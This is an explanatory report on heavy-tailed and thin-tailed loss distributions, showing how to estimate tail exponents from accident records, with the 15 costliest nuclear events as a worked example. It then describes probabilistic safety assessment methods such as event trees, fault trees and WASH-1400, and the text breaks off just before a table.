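# Heavy-tailed and thin-tailed losses from nuclear, industrial and AI incidents

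## What thin-tailed and heavy-tailed losses are

A loss distribution describes how large accidents of a given kind are and how often they reach each size. In a thin-tailed distribution, the sizes cluster, so the worst accident on record is only a few times the average and the next record will probably be only a little larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a single disaster can cause greater losses than all the earlier accidents combined. The "tail" is the part of the distribution that covers the largest and least likely losses. Insurers, plant engineers and regulators need to know which pattern they face, because a long run of small accidents is reassuring if the tail is thin but much less so if it is heavy. People have long asked this question about nuclear power and heavy industry, and they now ask it about artificial intelligence, which has a short record of incidents.

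Cooke and Nieboer (2011), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, contrast human height with hurricane damage. Someone who has never seen a person taller than 2 metres may one day meet one, but will not meet one who is 4 metres tall. Before 2005 the costliest hurricane in US history was Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars. Katrina then cost $91 billion, more than double the old record.

### The exponential as the dividing line

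A loss, or severity, is the size of one incident in a stated unit, such as dollars, deaths or radiation released. The survival function S(x) is the probability that a loss is at least x. It falls from 1 towards 0 as x grows, and how fast it falls determines whether the tail is thin or heavy.

Tails are usually compared with the exponential curve e^(−rx), which drops by a constant factor with each further unit of loss. Under the standard definition, given by Nair, Wierman and Zwart in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every rate r above zero, the ratio S(x) / e^(−rx) has no upper bound as x increases. Here S(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x. A heavy tail therefore falls more slowly than any exponential curve. All other distributions are thin-tailed, which Nair and colleagues call "light-tailed".

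Three distributions cover most of what follows. The exponential has a single parameter, the mean loss m:

S(x) = e^(−x/m)

An accident that has already passed $500 million goes on, on average, to cost m more, exactly as a fresh accident would.

A lognormal loss is one whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, a shape that tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. With median loss M and a spread σ in the logarithm,

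S(x) = 1 − Φ( ln(x/M) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The mean is M × e^(σ²/2).

The Pareto distribution has a minimum loss L and a tail exponent α:

S(x) = (L/x)^α, for x at or above L

Doubling the size of a loss multiplies the probability of exceeding it by 2^(−α), whether the step is from $10 million to $20 million or from $10 billion to $20 billion. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the mean is αL/(α − 1).

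The three are easy to compare using −ln S(x), which grows like x for the exponential, roughly like (ln x)² for the lognormal, and like ln x for the Pareto. Bladt and Yslas (2021), in *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions*, define families of distributions by how this quantity grows. One is the Weibull type, where the main term grows like a power of x and the tail is heavy if that power is below 1.

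Few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values, according to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. Analysts therefore usually apply a power law only to the tail, above some threshold, and use another curve for smaller losses.

### "Heavy", "fat" and "long"

Sources define these terms differently. Powers and Xu (2025), in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures*, reserve "heavy-tailed" for power laws, which excludes the lognormal. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) uses "fat-tailed" for power laws and "heavy-tailed" for a broader class that includes the lognormal. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, avoids "heavy" and "long" because he considers them ambiguous, and applies "fat" to power laws and to other tails extreme enough to be mistaken for power laws.

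AI safety teaching materials often use "long-tailed" to mean heavy-tailed. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a textbook section, gives forest fires as an example, because fire spreads from tree to tree, and contrasts them with shark attacks, which are thin-tailed because a shark cannot usually attack many people at once. In mathematics, "long-tailed" has a separate technical meaning. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) sets out an ordering in which every distribution with a power-law tail is long-tailed and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but the reverse is not true in either case.

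From here on, this report uses "heavy-tailed" in the broad sense, which includes both lognormal and power-law losses, and "power-law" for the narrower class. The symbol α means the exponent of the survival function. Some papers instead report the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. For example, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists 1.80 for the intensity of wars, which corresponds to an α of 0.80. Comparing published exponents therefore requires first checking which kind each paper reports.

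### Two kinds of accident with the same average

Suppose accidents in two technologies both have a mean loss of $100 million. Losses from technology A follow an exponential distribution, and losses from technology B follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $33.3 million (the mean is 1.5 × 33.3 / 0.5 ≈ 100).

In technology A, the probability of a loss above $1 billion is e^(−10), or about 0.000045. In technology B, it is (33.3/1000)^1.5, or about 0.006, which is roughly 130 times as high. The table also includes a lognormal distribution with the same mean (median $32.5 million, σ = 1.5).

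| Loss of at least | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| $500 million | 0.0067 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| $1 billion | 0.000045 | 0.011 | 0.0061 |
| $10 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000067 | 0.00019 |

For everyday accidents, technology B looks safer than A. Its median loss is $53 million, compared with $69 million for A, and 81% of its accidents cost less than the average, compared with 63% of A's. An accident in B is less likely than one in A to exceed any given loss between about $45 million and $350 million, but more likely to exceed any larger amount. Losses over $1 billion occur in six of every thousand accidents in B and account for 18% of its expected cost, compared with about 0.05% of A's. When a loss exceeds $1 billion, its expected size is $3 billion in B and $1.1 billion in A.

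The lognormal in the table gives a higher chance of a $1 billion loss than the Pareto does, although its tail is lighter and its probability is the lower of the two by the time losses reach $10 billion. With σ = 0.5 and the same mean, the lognormal chance of a $1 billion loss is about 6 in 10 million, far below even the exponential's. Taleb describes the lognormal as thin-tailed at low variance and close to the very heavy-tailed at high variance. "Heavy-tailed" describes how a distribution behaves as x grows, and the parameters determine whether that behavior appears at loss sizes that matter in practice.

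### Infinite variance and infinite mean

A loss distribution can have an infinite mean even though every accident costs a finite amount. The easiest way to see why is to add up the mean in tenfold steps of loss size.

With α = 1.5, losses ten times as large are 10^1.5, or about 32, times as rare. The band from $1 billion to $10 billion therefore adds about 10/32 as much to the mean as the band from $100 million to $1 billion. Each later band shrinks by the same factor, so the sum converges. With α = 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so every band adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit. With α below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

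The variance depends on squared losses, so the same step multiplies a band's contribution by 100/32, about 3, when α = 1.5. Technology B therefore has a finite mean and an infinite variance. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state that for a Pareto loss, the average of the nth power of the loss is infinite exactly when α is n or less. For exponential and lognormal losses, all these averages are finite.

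When a loss distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any actual record is still finite, but it does not converge to a fixed value as the record grows. Each new giant loss pulls it upwards, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* adds that a second record of the same length could give a wildly different figure. The effect is easy to reproduce with the reciprocals of random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1. When Cooke and Nieboer plotted the running average of 1,000 Pareto draws with this exponent, it drifted upwards, while the same plot for an exponential distribution approached the true mean. They also found a rising average in US property damage from natural disasters between 2000 and 2008, but they warn that a single plot of this sort cannot show whether the cause is a real trend over time or an infinite mean.

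For α between 1 and 2, the sample average still converges, because the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean, as Taleb notes. Cooke and Nieboer are wrong to write that it does not. But convergence is very slow. With a finite variance, the typical error shrinks like 1/√n as the number n of accidents grows, so a tenfold improvement takes 100 times as many accidents. With α = 1.5, the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), and the same improvement takes 1,000 times as many. Taleb calculates that matching the precision of 30 observations from a normal distribution takes 737 observations for a one-sided power-law tail with α = 1.5, and about 1.9 million with α = 1.25. (His figures are for stable distributions, a family with power-law tails.) When α is this low, a few dozen serious accidents are too few to estimate a technology's average loss reliably.

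Cooke and Nieboer report that actuaries at the US National Flood Insurance Program gave the results of 2005, the year of hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma, a weight of 1% in their historical average to keep that year from overwhelming the earlier ones. If flood losses are heavy-tailed, that year contains most of the information about the average.

The world contains a finite amount of money and a finite number of people, so losses have an upper limit, and any distribution with an upper limit is formally thin-tailed. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the losses better over the range that people observe. They cite estimates of α around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and around 0.7 for some windstorm losses. Estimates for nuclear accidents also fall below 1. Imposing an upper limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends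 heavily on the limit. With α = 0.7, raising the limit a hundredfold roughly quadruples the mean. The finite mean is therefore of little use unless the analyst has a good reason for choosing that particular limit.

### The largest loss's share of the total

Taleb illustrates another difference with pairs of people. If two people's heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if their wealth adds up to $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) calls this the principle of a single big jump. When losses are heavy-tailed, an unusually bad total nearly always comes from one enormous loss rather than many moderate ones.

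The same thing shows up in a long record. For a Pareto distribution, the expected value of the largest of n losses is

n × L × B(n, 1 − 1/α)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in calculus. For large n this grows like n^(1/α). In technology B, the expected largest of 100 accidents is about $1.9 billion, against an expected total of $10 billion. In technology A it is about $520 million, against the same total. After 10,000 accidents the largest loss is still about 4% of the expected total in B, and about 0.1% in A.

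The worst accident is also more likely to be far worse than the rest in technology B. Among 100 accidents, the chance that the worst is more than twice as bad as the second worst is about 35% in technology B and 2% in technology A.

In both technologies, the largest loss's share of the total eventually shrinks to zero as losses accumulate. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects theorems showing that this happens if and only if the mean loss is finite. For a power law with α below 1, the mean is infinite, so the share does not shrink to zero. The average ratio of the total to the largest loss tends to 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.7, the total is on average about 3.3 times the largest loss, however long the record gets.

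### Frequency, rarity and surprise

Everything so far concerns severity. Frequency, the number of incidents in a given period, is separate, and risk analysts usually model the two separately, though Powers and Xu note that they need not be independent. At ten accidents a year, the return period of a loss above $1 billion (the average time between such losses) is about 16 years for technology B and 2,200 years for technology A. Losses this large would be equally frequent in both only if technology A had about 130 times as many accidents as technology B.

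How often a type of accident happens doesn't determine whether its losses have a thin or heavy tail. A machine that fails once in a thousand years and always does $100 million of damage is about as thin-tailed as possible. Forest fires are common and have heavy tails.

Pooling losses from different sites can produce a heavy tail even when no single site has one. Suppose losses at every site are exponential, but the mean loss varies from site to site. Powers and Xu prove, under mild conditions, that the pooled losses have a power-law tail if and only if the distribution of those means has one.

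A "black swan", a term Taleb made popular, is a consequential event that falls outside what a particular observer expected or could model. The September 11 attacks were a black swan for the victims but, as Taleb says, not for the terrorists. A billion-dollar accident in technology B would astonish an analyst who had assumed an exponential curve but seem unremarkable to one who had assumed the Pareto. The surprise comes from the observer's model rather than the heavy tail itself, though heavy tails make such mistakes more serious.

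Short records make that kind of surprise likely. In technology B, a run of 100 accidents contains no loss above $1 billion about 54% of the time, and an analyst who had only that run could easily and wrongly conclude that the tail is thin. Taleb points out that one enormous loss can rule out a thin tail, but no number of years without such a loss can prove that the tail is thin.

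## How to estimate a tail from a record of losses

To estimate α from a list of past accidents and their losses, an analyst first decides what counts as one event, what unit to use, and how to make old losses comparable with new ones. The analyst then plots the losses, picks a threshold, fits a curve to the losses above it, tests that curve against alternatives, and works out how uncertain the estimate is.

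### Events, units and adjustments

Analysts should define an event in writing before they look at the sizes of the losses, because otherwise it is easy to remember the spectacular cases and forget the dull ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) counts any unintentional incident at a nuclear energy facility that caused at least one death or $50,000 of property damage, including incidents at mines, in fuel transport and at enrichment plants. The definition must also specify when several failures count as one event, because the formulas below assume that losses are independent. The three reactors at Fukushima melted down after the same tsunami, so their failures were not independent and should be listed as one event.

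Measuring losses in dollars lets an analyst add up different kinds of harm, but the conversions are debatable. Wheatley and colleagues add $6 million per death, a lower bound on the values that US agencies use, to the costs of clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines. Counting deaths or radiation requires fewer assumptions but ranks the accidents differently. In the Wheatley list, a 1955 accident at Sellafield in England cost $2.9 billion and released almost no radiation, while Three Mile Island cost $2.8 billion and had one of the largest releases. An α estimated from dollar losses therefore doesn't apply to deaths or radiation.

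Old losses need to be converted to current prices. US consumer prices rose about sixfold between 1970 and 2013, so a $200 million accident from 1970 would fall below a $1 billion threshold only if it were not converted.

Exposure is the amount of activity that could have produced an accident, such as the number of reactors running. It matters mainly for estimating how often accidents happen. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, put the rate of accidents costing over $20 million at 0.29% per reactor per year, or about 1.3 accidents a year across 443 reactors. The estimate of α needs no adjustment for exposure unless the systems have changed, for example because plants have grown or cities have spread towards them.

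### Two plots

In a plot of the survival function, the i-th largest of n losses has height i/n. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α, a lognormal bends gently downwards, and an exponential falls away steeply.

The plot is useful for spotting mistakes and sudden breaks, but it is poor evidence for a particular curve. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. A power law has to look straight on these axes, but small samples from many other distributions also look straight.

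A second plot shows the mean excess, which is the average amount by which losses above a level v exceed v. For exponential losses, it stays at the mean loss m as v increases. For a Pareto distribution, it is v/(α − 1), which rises in a straight line. In technology B from the previous section, where α = 1.5, accidents above $500 million exceed that level by $1 billion on average, and accidents above $1 billion exceed it by $2 billion. A rising mean-excess plot therefore suggests a heavy tail.

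When α is 1 or less, as estimates for nuclear losses suggest, the mean excess does not exist. An analyst can still plot it from a finite record, but the plot does not settle on a fixed line as the record grows. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* offers a replacement. For every pair of losses above v, the analyst divides the difference between the two by their sum, then averages the results. For a Pareto distribution this average is the same at every v, so a sloping line is evidence against a pure power law. The average is about 0.57 when α = 0.5, 0.39 when α = 1 and 0.23 when α = 2.

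### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold u is too low, ordinary accidents that don't follow the tail's pattern distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few losses remain. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing u, which can give very different thresholds. For one record of summer rainfall in Padua, one automated rule gave a threshold of 13.6 mm, the lowest considered, which left 663 observations. Another gave 47.6 mm, which left 54.

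Analysts often plot the estimate of α against the number of losses used and look by eye for a flat stretch. Belzile and Davison call this notoriously difficult with the standard version, the Hill plot, because the curve is so rough. Neighbouring estimates also share most of their data, so a flat stretch is weaker evidence than it looks.

Clauset and colleagues prefer to choose the threshold by a rule. For each candidate threshold, they fit a power law to the losses above it and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). They keep the threshold with the smallest gap. The rule is objective and easy to automate, but in their demanding test it needed about 1,000 losses in the tail to work well, and few accident records have that many. Belzile and Davison cite later work showing that the rule tends to set the threshold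 too high and gives less accurate estimates of α than the best available choice.

For accidents, the quality of reporting often limits how low the threshold can be. Hofert and Wüthrich use $20 million because the reporting of smaller losses seemed arbitrary to them, and more than half of those losses came from the United States. The estimate also needs enough losses. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 above the threshold, and Clauset and colleagues treat results from fewer than about 50 with caution.

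### Fitting the tail

If losses above u follow a Pareto distribution, then ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Averaging the logarithms and taking the reciprocal gives the estimator

α = n / Σ ln(x/u)

where the sum runs over the n losses at or above u. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the α under which the observed losses would have been most probable, and statisticians also know it as the Hill estimator. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is about α/√n. With 25 losses that is 20% of α, and with 100 losses it is 10%. Clauset and colleagues use the density exponent, so their formula has an extra "1 +" in front.

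A single estimate can't show whether a tail is heavy, because the estimator always returns a positive, finite α, even from thin-tailed losses. Technology A's losses, for example, are exponential with a mean of $100 million. With many accidents above a threshold of $200 million, the estimate would settle at about 2.8, which looks like a moderately heavy power law. Raising the threshold to $500 million would increase the estimate to 5.9, and higher thresholds would increase it further.

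The generalized Pareto distribution avoids this by covering both cases. The probability that a loss above u exceeds it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential, and when ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. The choice of this family has a theoretical basis: for a very broad class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow it. It is also the family behind the straight line in the mean-excess plot. Ghosh and Resnick (2010), in *When does the mean excess plot look linear?*, conclude that, under some extra assumptions, no other family produces one.

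The added flexibility makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the simpler estimator. If the true α is 1.5, then ξ is 0.67, and 25 losses give a standard error of 0.33, so ξ = 0 is only two standard errors away. The approximation is rough with so few losses. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. Hofert and Wüthrich get α = 0.56 from the simple estimator and 0.73 from the generalized Pareto, using the same 61 nuclear losses.

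### Testing the fit against rivals

Software will fit a power law to any list of numbers. Clauset and colleagues therefore add two tests.

The goodness-of-fit test checks whether the observed losses lie further from the fitted power law than chance would explain. The analyst records the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the losses and the fitted curve, generates a few thousand artificial records from the fitted model, and refits each one from scratch. The p-value is the share of artificial records that lie further from their own fitted curves than the real record does from its own. Refitting matters because a curve lies closer to the data it was fitted to. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less.

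A high p-value shows only that the data do not contradict the power law. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* gives an example with 40 losses from wind disasters. Earlier goodness-of-fit tests had accepted a Pareto distribution, with α between about 0.6 and 0.8. But the pair-based plot slopes steeply downwards, and the corresponding α rises from 0.79 for all the losses to 2.89 for the ten largest.

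The likelihood-ratio test compares two candidate curves directly. With fitted densities f₁ and f₂, it computes

R = Σ [ ln f₁(x) − ln f₂(x) ]

over all losses above the threshold. A positive R favours the first curve. To check that R isn't just noise, divide it by s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the bracketed terms. A result between about −1.6 and 1.6 means that the data can't decide, which is useful to know. (When one curve is a special case of the other, the test needs a different formula.)

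Clauset and colleagues applied both tests to 24 datasets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. But the likelihood-ratio test ruled out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law failed for that dataset too. The dataset most like an accident record covered US power blackouts, 59 of which were above the chosen threshold of 230,000 customers. The power law fitted them well (p = 0.62), but the lognormal fitted about equally well, and the likelihood-ratio test could not firmly rule out even the exponential.

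### Why lognormals and power laws look alike

A lognormal curve on logarithmic axes is like a power law whose exponent slowly rises. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, show that as losses grow by a factor k, the apparent exponent rises by

(ln k) / (2σ²)

For a lognormal with σ = 3.4, the tail exponent α rises by only 0.3 as losses grow a thousandfold. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a lognormal to all nuclear losses above $20 million and got σ = 2.85, which implies a rise of 0.28 as losses grow a hundredfold. Such a rise is easy to miss because, when α is near 0.7, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.1 with 50 losses and 0.2 with 15.

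More data may do little to distinguish a Pareto distribution from a lognormal one. *A goodness of fit test for the Pareto distribution* (2018) reports how often its test rejected the Pareto when the data were lognormal. With σ = 2.5, it did so in 19% of samples of 50 and 61% of samples of 100. With σ = 3, it did so in 4% of samples of 50 and only 12% of samples of 1,000. Since the test rejects a true Pareto about 5% of the time, it barely distinguishes the two distributions when σ = 3 at the sample sizes that accident records reach.

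A test designed specifically to distinguish a Pareto tail from a lognormal one can do better than the general likelihood-ratio test. Malevergne and colleagues use one based on the logarithms ln(x/u), whose standard deviation equals their mean if the tail is Pareto and is smaller than their mean if it is lognormal. They applied it to US city populations, about which two economists had reached opposite conclusions. They found no evidence against a Pareto for the largest 1,000 or so cities, with α about 1.4, but the test favoured the lognormal when smaller cities were included. Clauset and colleagues applied the general test to the same census and could not separate the two curves for the 580 largest cities. The curves would be harder to distinguish, even with the specialised test, if there were far fewer than a thousand observations or if σ were much larger than the 1.25 found for all the cities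 together.

### The 15 costliest nuclear events

Beyond Nuclear's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* reproduces a list of the 15 costliest nuclear events from the team behind *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. Their costs in billions of dollars are 259 (Chernobyl), 166 (Fukushima), 15.5, 11, 3.5, 2.5, 2.1, 2, 1.9, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. Fifteen events is fewer than any of the recommended minimums, but the arithmetic is easy to follow with a list this short.

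With u = $1 billion, each event contributes the natural logarithm of its cost in billions. Chernobyl contributes 5.56, Fukushima 5.11 and the third event 2.74, while the two $1 billion events contribute nothing. The sum is 20.69, so

α = 15 / 20.69 = 0.73

with a standard error of 0.73/√15 = 0.19.

The cost of Chernobyl is disputed, and Wheatley and colleagues (2015) put it at $32.1 billion, an eighth of the figure in the list. Replacing 259 with 32.1 lowers Chernobyl's contribution to 3.47 and the sum to 18.60, which raises α to 0.81. The total cost of the 15 events falls by almost half, from $470 billion to $243 billion. The estimate of α changes less than the total because it uses the logarithms of the losses, so the eightfold disagreement changes the sum by only about 2 in about 20.

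The table also includes other changes: using the first estimate of $28 billion for Fukushima, as Hofert and Wüthrich did, counting Fukushima as three equal accidents, and raising the threshold.

| Version of the list | Events | α | Standard error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 | 0.73 | 0.19 | $470 billion |
| Chernobyl at $32.1 billion | 15 | 0.81 | 0.21 | $243 billion |
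| Chernobyl at $32.1 billion, Fukushima at $28 billion | 15 | 0.89 | 0.23 | $105 billion |
| Fukushima split into three equal events | 17 | 0.62 | 0.15 | $470 billion |
| Threshold of $2 billion | 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | $462 billion |

Splitting Fukushima makes the tail look heavier because it replaces one enormous loss with three. It also shrinks the standard error, which is misleading because the split adds no information.

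Every α in the table is below 1, which would mean an infinite mean, but the rows use largely the same events, so the evidence is weaker than their agreement suggests. An exact interval for small samples comes from the fact that 2n times the true α, divided by the estimate, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For the published list, the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.14, so these 15 events alone don't rule out an α slightly above 1, with a finite mean. The estimator is also too high on average by a factor of n/(n − 1), and correcting for that lowers the estimate from 0.73 to 0.68.

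The uncertainty in α matters much more when the analyst extrapolates. With α = 0.73, about 3.5% of events above $1 billion would pass $100 billion. That share would be 15% at the low end of the interval for α and 0.5% at the high end.

The largest gap between the fitted and observed curves is 0.23, at $1.3 billion. About one in six samples of 15 losses from a true power law would have a gap that large, so the test doesn't reject the power law. When the power law is compared with an exponential curve for the amounts above $1 billion, R is 25.7 in the power law's favour, or 4.9 after dividing by s√n. Fifteen events are enough to reject the exponential's thin tail decisively, because an exponential is very unlikely to produce a dozen losses below $12 billion alongside two above $150 billion.

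The lognormal is harder to rule out. Wheatley and colleagues fitted one to their whole record, with a median of about $21 million and σ = 2.85. If nuclear losses followed it, the estimator applied to many events above $1 billion would return α = 0.76, almost the same as the figure from the list. The specialised test doesn't distinguish the lognormal from the Pareto either. In the list, the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.27 times their mean, which gives the lognormal no support, since the expected ratio is about 0.87 for this lognormal and 1 for the Pareto. But with 15 events the ratio varies by about 0.2 from sample to sample, which is more than the difference between those two values.

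The two curves diverge at larger losses. Given an event above $1 billion, a loss above $100 billion is twice as likely under the power law as under the lognormal, and a loss above $1 trillion is about seven times as likely. The outlier tests described later address whether Chernobyl and Fukushima are too large even for the power law.

### Common errors

The oldest shortcut is to fit a straight line to the points on a log-log plot by ordinary regression and read α off the slope. Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial losses with a true α of 1.5. Regression on a histogram gave 0.39, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* reports similar problems in its own simulation. Regression on the survival function came much closer, at 1.49, but its stated error was far too small because regression treats neighbouring points on that curve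 as independent when they share almost all their data. The same thing happens with real losses. For the 61 nuclear accidents, Hofert and Wüthrich report a regression estimate of 0.637 with a standard error of 0.008, against 0.564 and 0.073 for maximum likelihood. The gap between the two estimates is about nine times the regression's standard error. A high r², the usual measure of how well a line fits, doesn't show that losses follow a power law, because lognormal data often produce one too.

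Missing small events make a tail look heavier than it is. The estimator depends on the average of ln(x/u), and leaving out small losses raises that average, which lowers the estimate of α. In an extreme case, an analyst might set u at $20 million for the 15 events above, forgetting that the list omits everything between $20 million and $1 billion. The estimate would drop from 0.73 to 0.19. Real gaps in reporting have the same effect, though less obviously. Wheatley and colleagues find that their α falls when they lower the threshold below $20 million. The remedy is to raise the threshold until the record above it is probably complete.

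Pooling losses from different types of system can produce a tail that none of them has on its own. For example, sites with exponential losses can together produce a power law if their averages differ enough (see the previous section). A pooled fit may still be right for the whole group as long as the mix of systems stays the same, but Hofert and Wüthrich warn that theirs describes only an average plant and that a particular plant may differ a great deal. Where there are enough data, it is worth fitting each type of system separately and checking whether the results agree.

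A process that changes over time causes similar trouble. Splitting the 15 events at 1980 gives α = 1.28 (standard error 0.45) for the eight earlier ones and 0.49 (standard error 0.18) for the seven later ones. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence of a change at best. Wheatley and colleagues use more data, comparing all losses above $20 million before and after 1980, and find different distributions (p = 0.015). However, they picked the date after noticing a change in the plot, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. In their pooled record, a lognormal fits clearly better than a single Pareto. They take this as a sign that the record mixes two periods with different tails. An analyst who ignored the dates could easily have concluded that nuclear losses are lognormal.

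Choosing the threshold after seeing the fit is perhaps the hardest error to avoid, since nearly every method of choosing one involves looking at the data. Hofert and Wüthrich began with a threshold of $20 million and estimated α = 0.56. They then noticed a break in the plot and refitted using only the 19 losses above about $150 million, which gave α = 0.79. Their reason was sensible, but the change lowered the estimated chance that an accident that has reached $150 million will go on to exceed $10 billion from about 9% to 4%. The standard errors of both estimates are calculated as if the threshold had been fixed from the start.

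A better approach is to write down the rule for choosing the threshold in advance, report α for a range of thresholds, and include the choice of threshold in the error estimate. The bootstrap does this last step by drawing many new records at random from the original, with repeats allowed, then choosing the threshold and estimating α again for each one. The spread of the estimates reflects both chance variation in the record and uncertainty about the threshold. For the 59 large blackouts, α is about 1.3 and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.17, but Clauset and colleagues report 0.3.

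## How engineers predict nuclear accident losses before they happen

Estimating the tail of a loss distribution requires a record of accidents, and American nuclear power had almost no such record in the early 1970s. About 50 commercial reactors were running, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. Engineers therefore calculated the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of the pumps, valves and people that would have to fail together to cause it. They call this method probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), or probabilistic risk assessment in the United States. Later accidents provide a check on their predictions of how often reactor cores melt and how large the losses are.

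### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so emergency pumps have to cool it. The pumps fail 1 time in 1,000, and the core then melts. The containment building fails in 1 melt out of 10, releasing radioactivity. Multiplying along the branches gives a core melt from this cause once in a million years and a release once in 10 million. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in a damaged core, for every kind of initial failure, to get the core damage frequency.

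Complete failures of emergency cooling are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting them, so the 1 in 1,000 for the pumps comes from a fault tree. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of the whole system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it. Suppose the plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. Cooling is lost only if both fail, so the analyst multiplies the two probabilities and gets 1 in 10,000. If any one of several faults would be enough to cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is nearly right when they are small.

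Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If 1 pump failure in 10 has a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance mistake, the system fails about 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third pump would cut the probability calculated by multiplying to 1 in a million, but the shared cause might disable all three.

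Early estimates of the probability of reactor accidents were badly wrong. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1960s calculation that put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The lower figure means one accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, blamed the error on uncertainty about common-cause failures and did not publish the report with the estimate.

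A single event can also both start an accident and disable the systems meant to deal with it. At Fukushima, emergency power was available after the earthquake until the tsunami knocked it out. Multiplying the chance of such a flood by the everyday chance that backup power fails would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening together. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that calculations of core damage frequency cannot account for this dependence, so their results are biased low.

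### The three levels

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) describes the three levels of PSA. Level 1 gives the frequency of core damage, level 2 gives the size and frequency of radioactive releases from the reactor building, and level 3 gives the harm to people and the environment.

For light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, engineers estimate core damage frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The estimate for a new reactor in Finland was 2 in a million. Large early releases of radioactive material are typically ten times rarer than core damage.

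Only level 3 estimates losses in dollars or deaths, and few studies go that far. As of 2012, the NRC had not sponsored a level 3 study since 1990. A typical PSA therefore estimates how often core damage will occur but gives no loss distribution, and so no value for α. To compare predicted losses with actual ones, researchers have had to use older studies, mainly one from 1975.

### Farmer's line and the Reactor Safety Study

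In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British reactor-safety specialist, proposed judging reactors on a graph of accident frequency against size, with both axes logarithmic. Griesmeyer and Okrent report in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* that he measured size by the release of iodine-131, a volatile product of nuclear fission. He drew a line with a slope of −1.5 to mark the highest acceptable frequency for each size, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare.

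Later British papers changed the slope of Farmer's line to −1. If accidents in every size band were as frequent as that line allowed, their sizes would follow a Pareto tail with α = 1, which has a finite mean only if there is an upper limit. The British calculations did assume a largest release. Farmer's line showed which accident frequencies regulators should accept, not how often accidents would happen.

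The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, predicted losses from reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the three-year project, which cost about $4 million. His team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to the 100 they expected to be running by about 1980. They calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and nearby population.

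They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but expected most melts to do little damage outside the plant. The last column of the table shows each of their frequencies divided by the frequency of a core melt.

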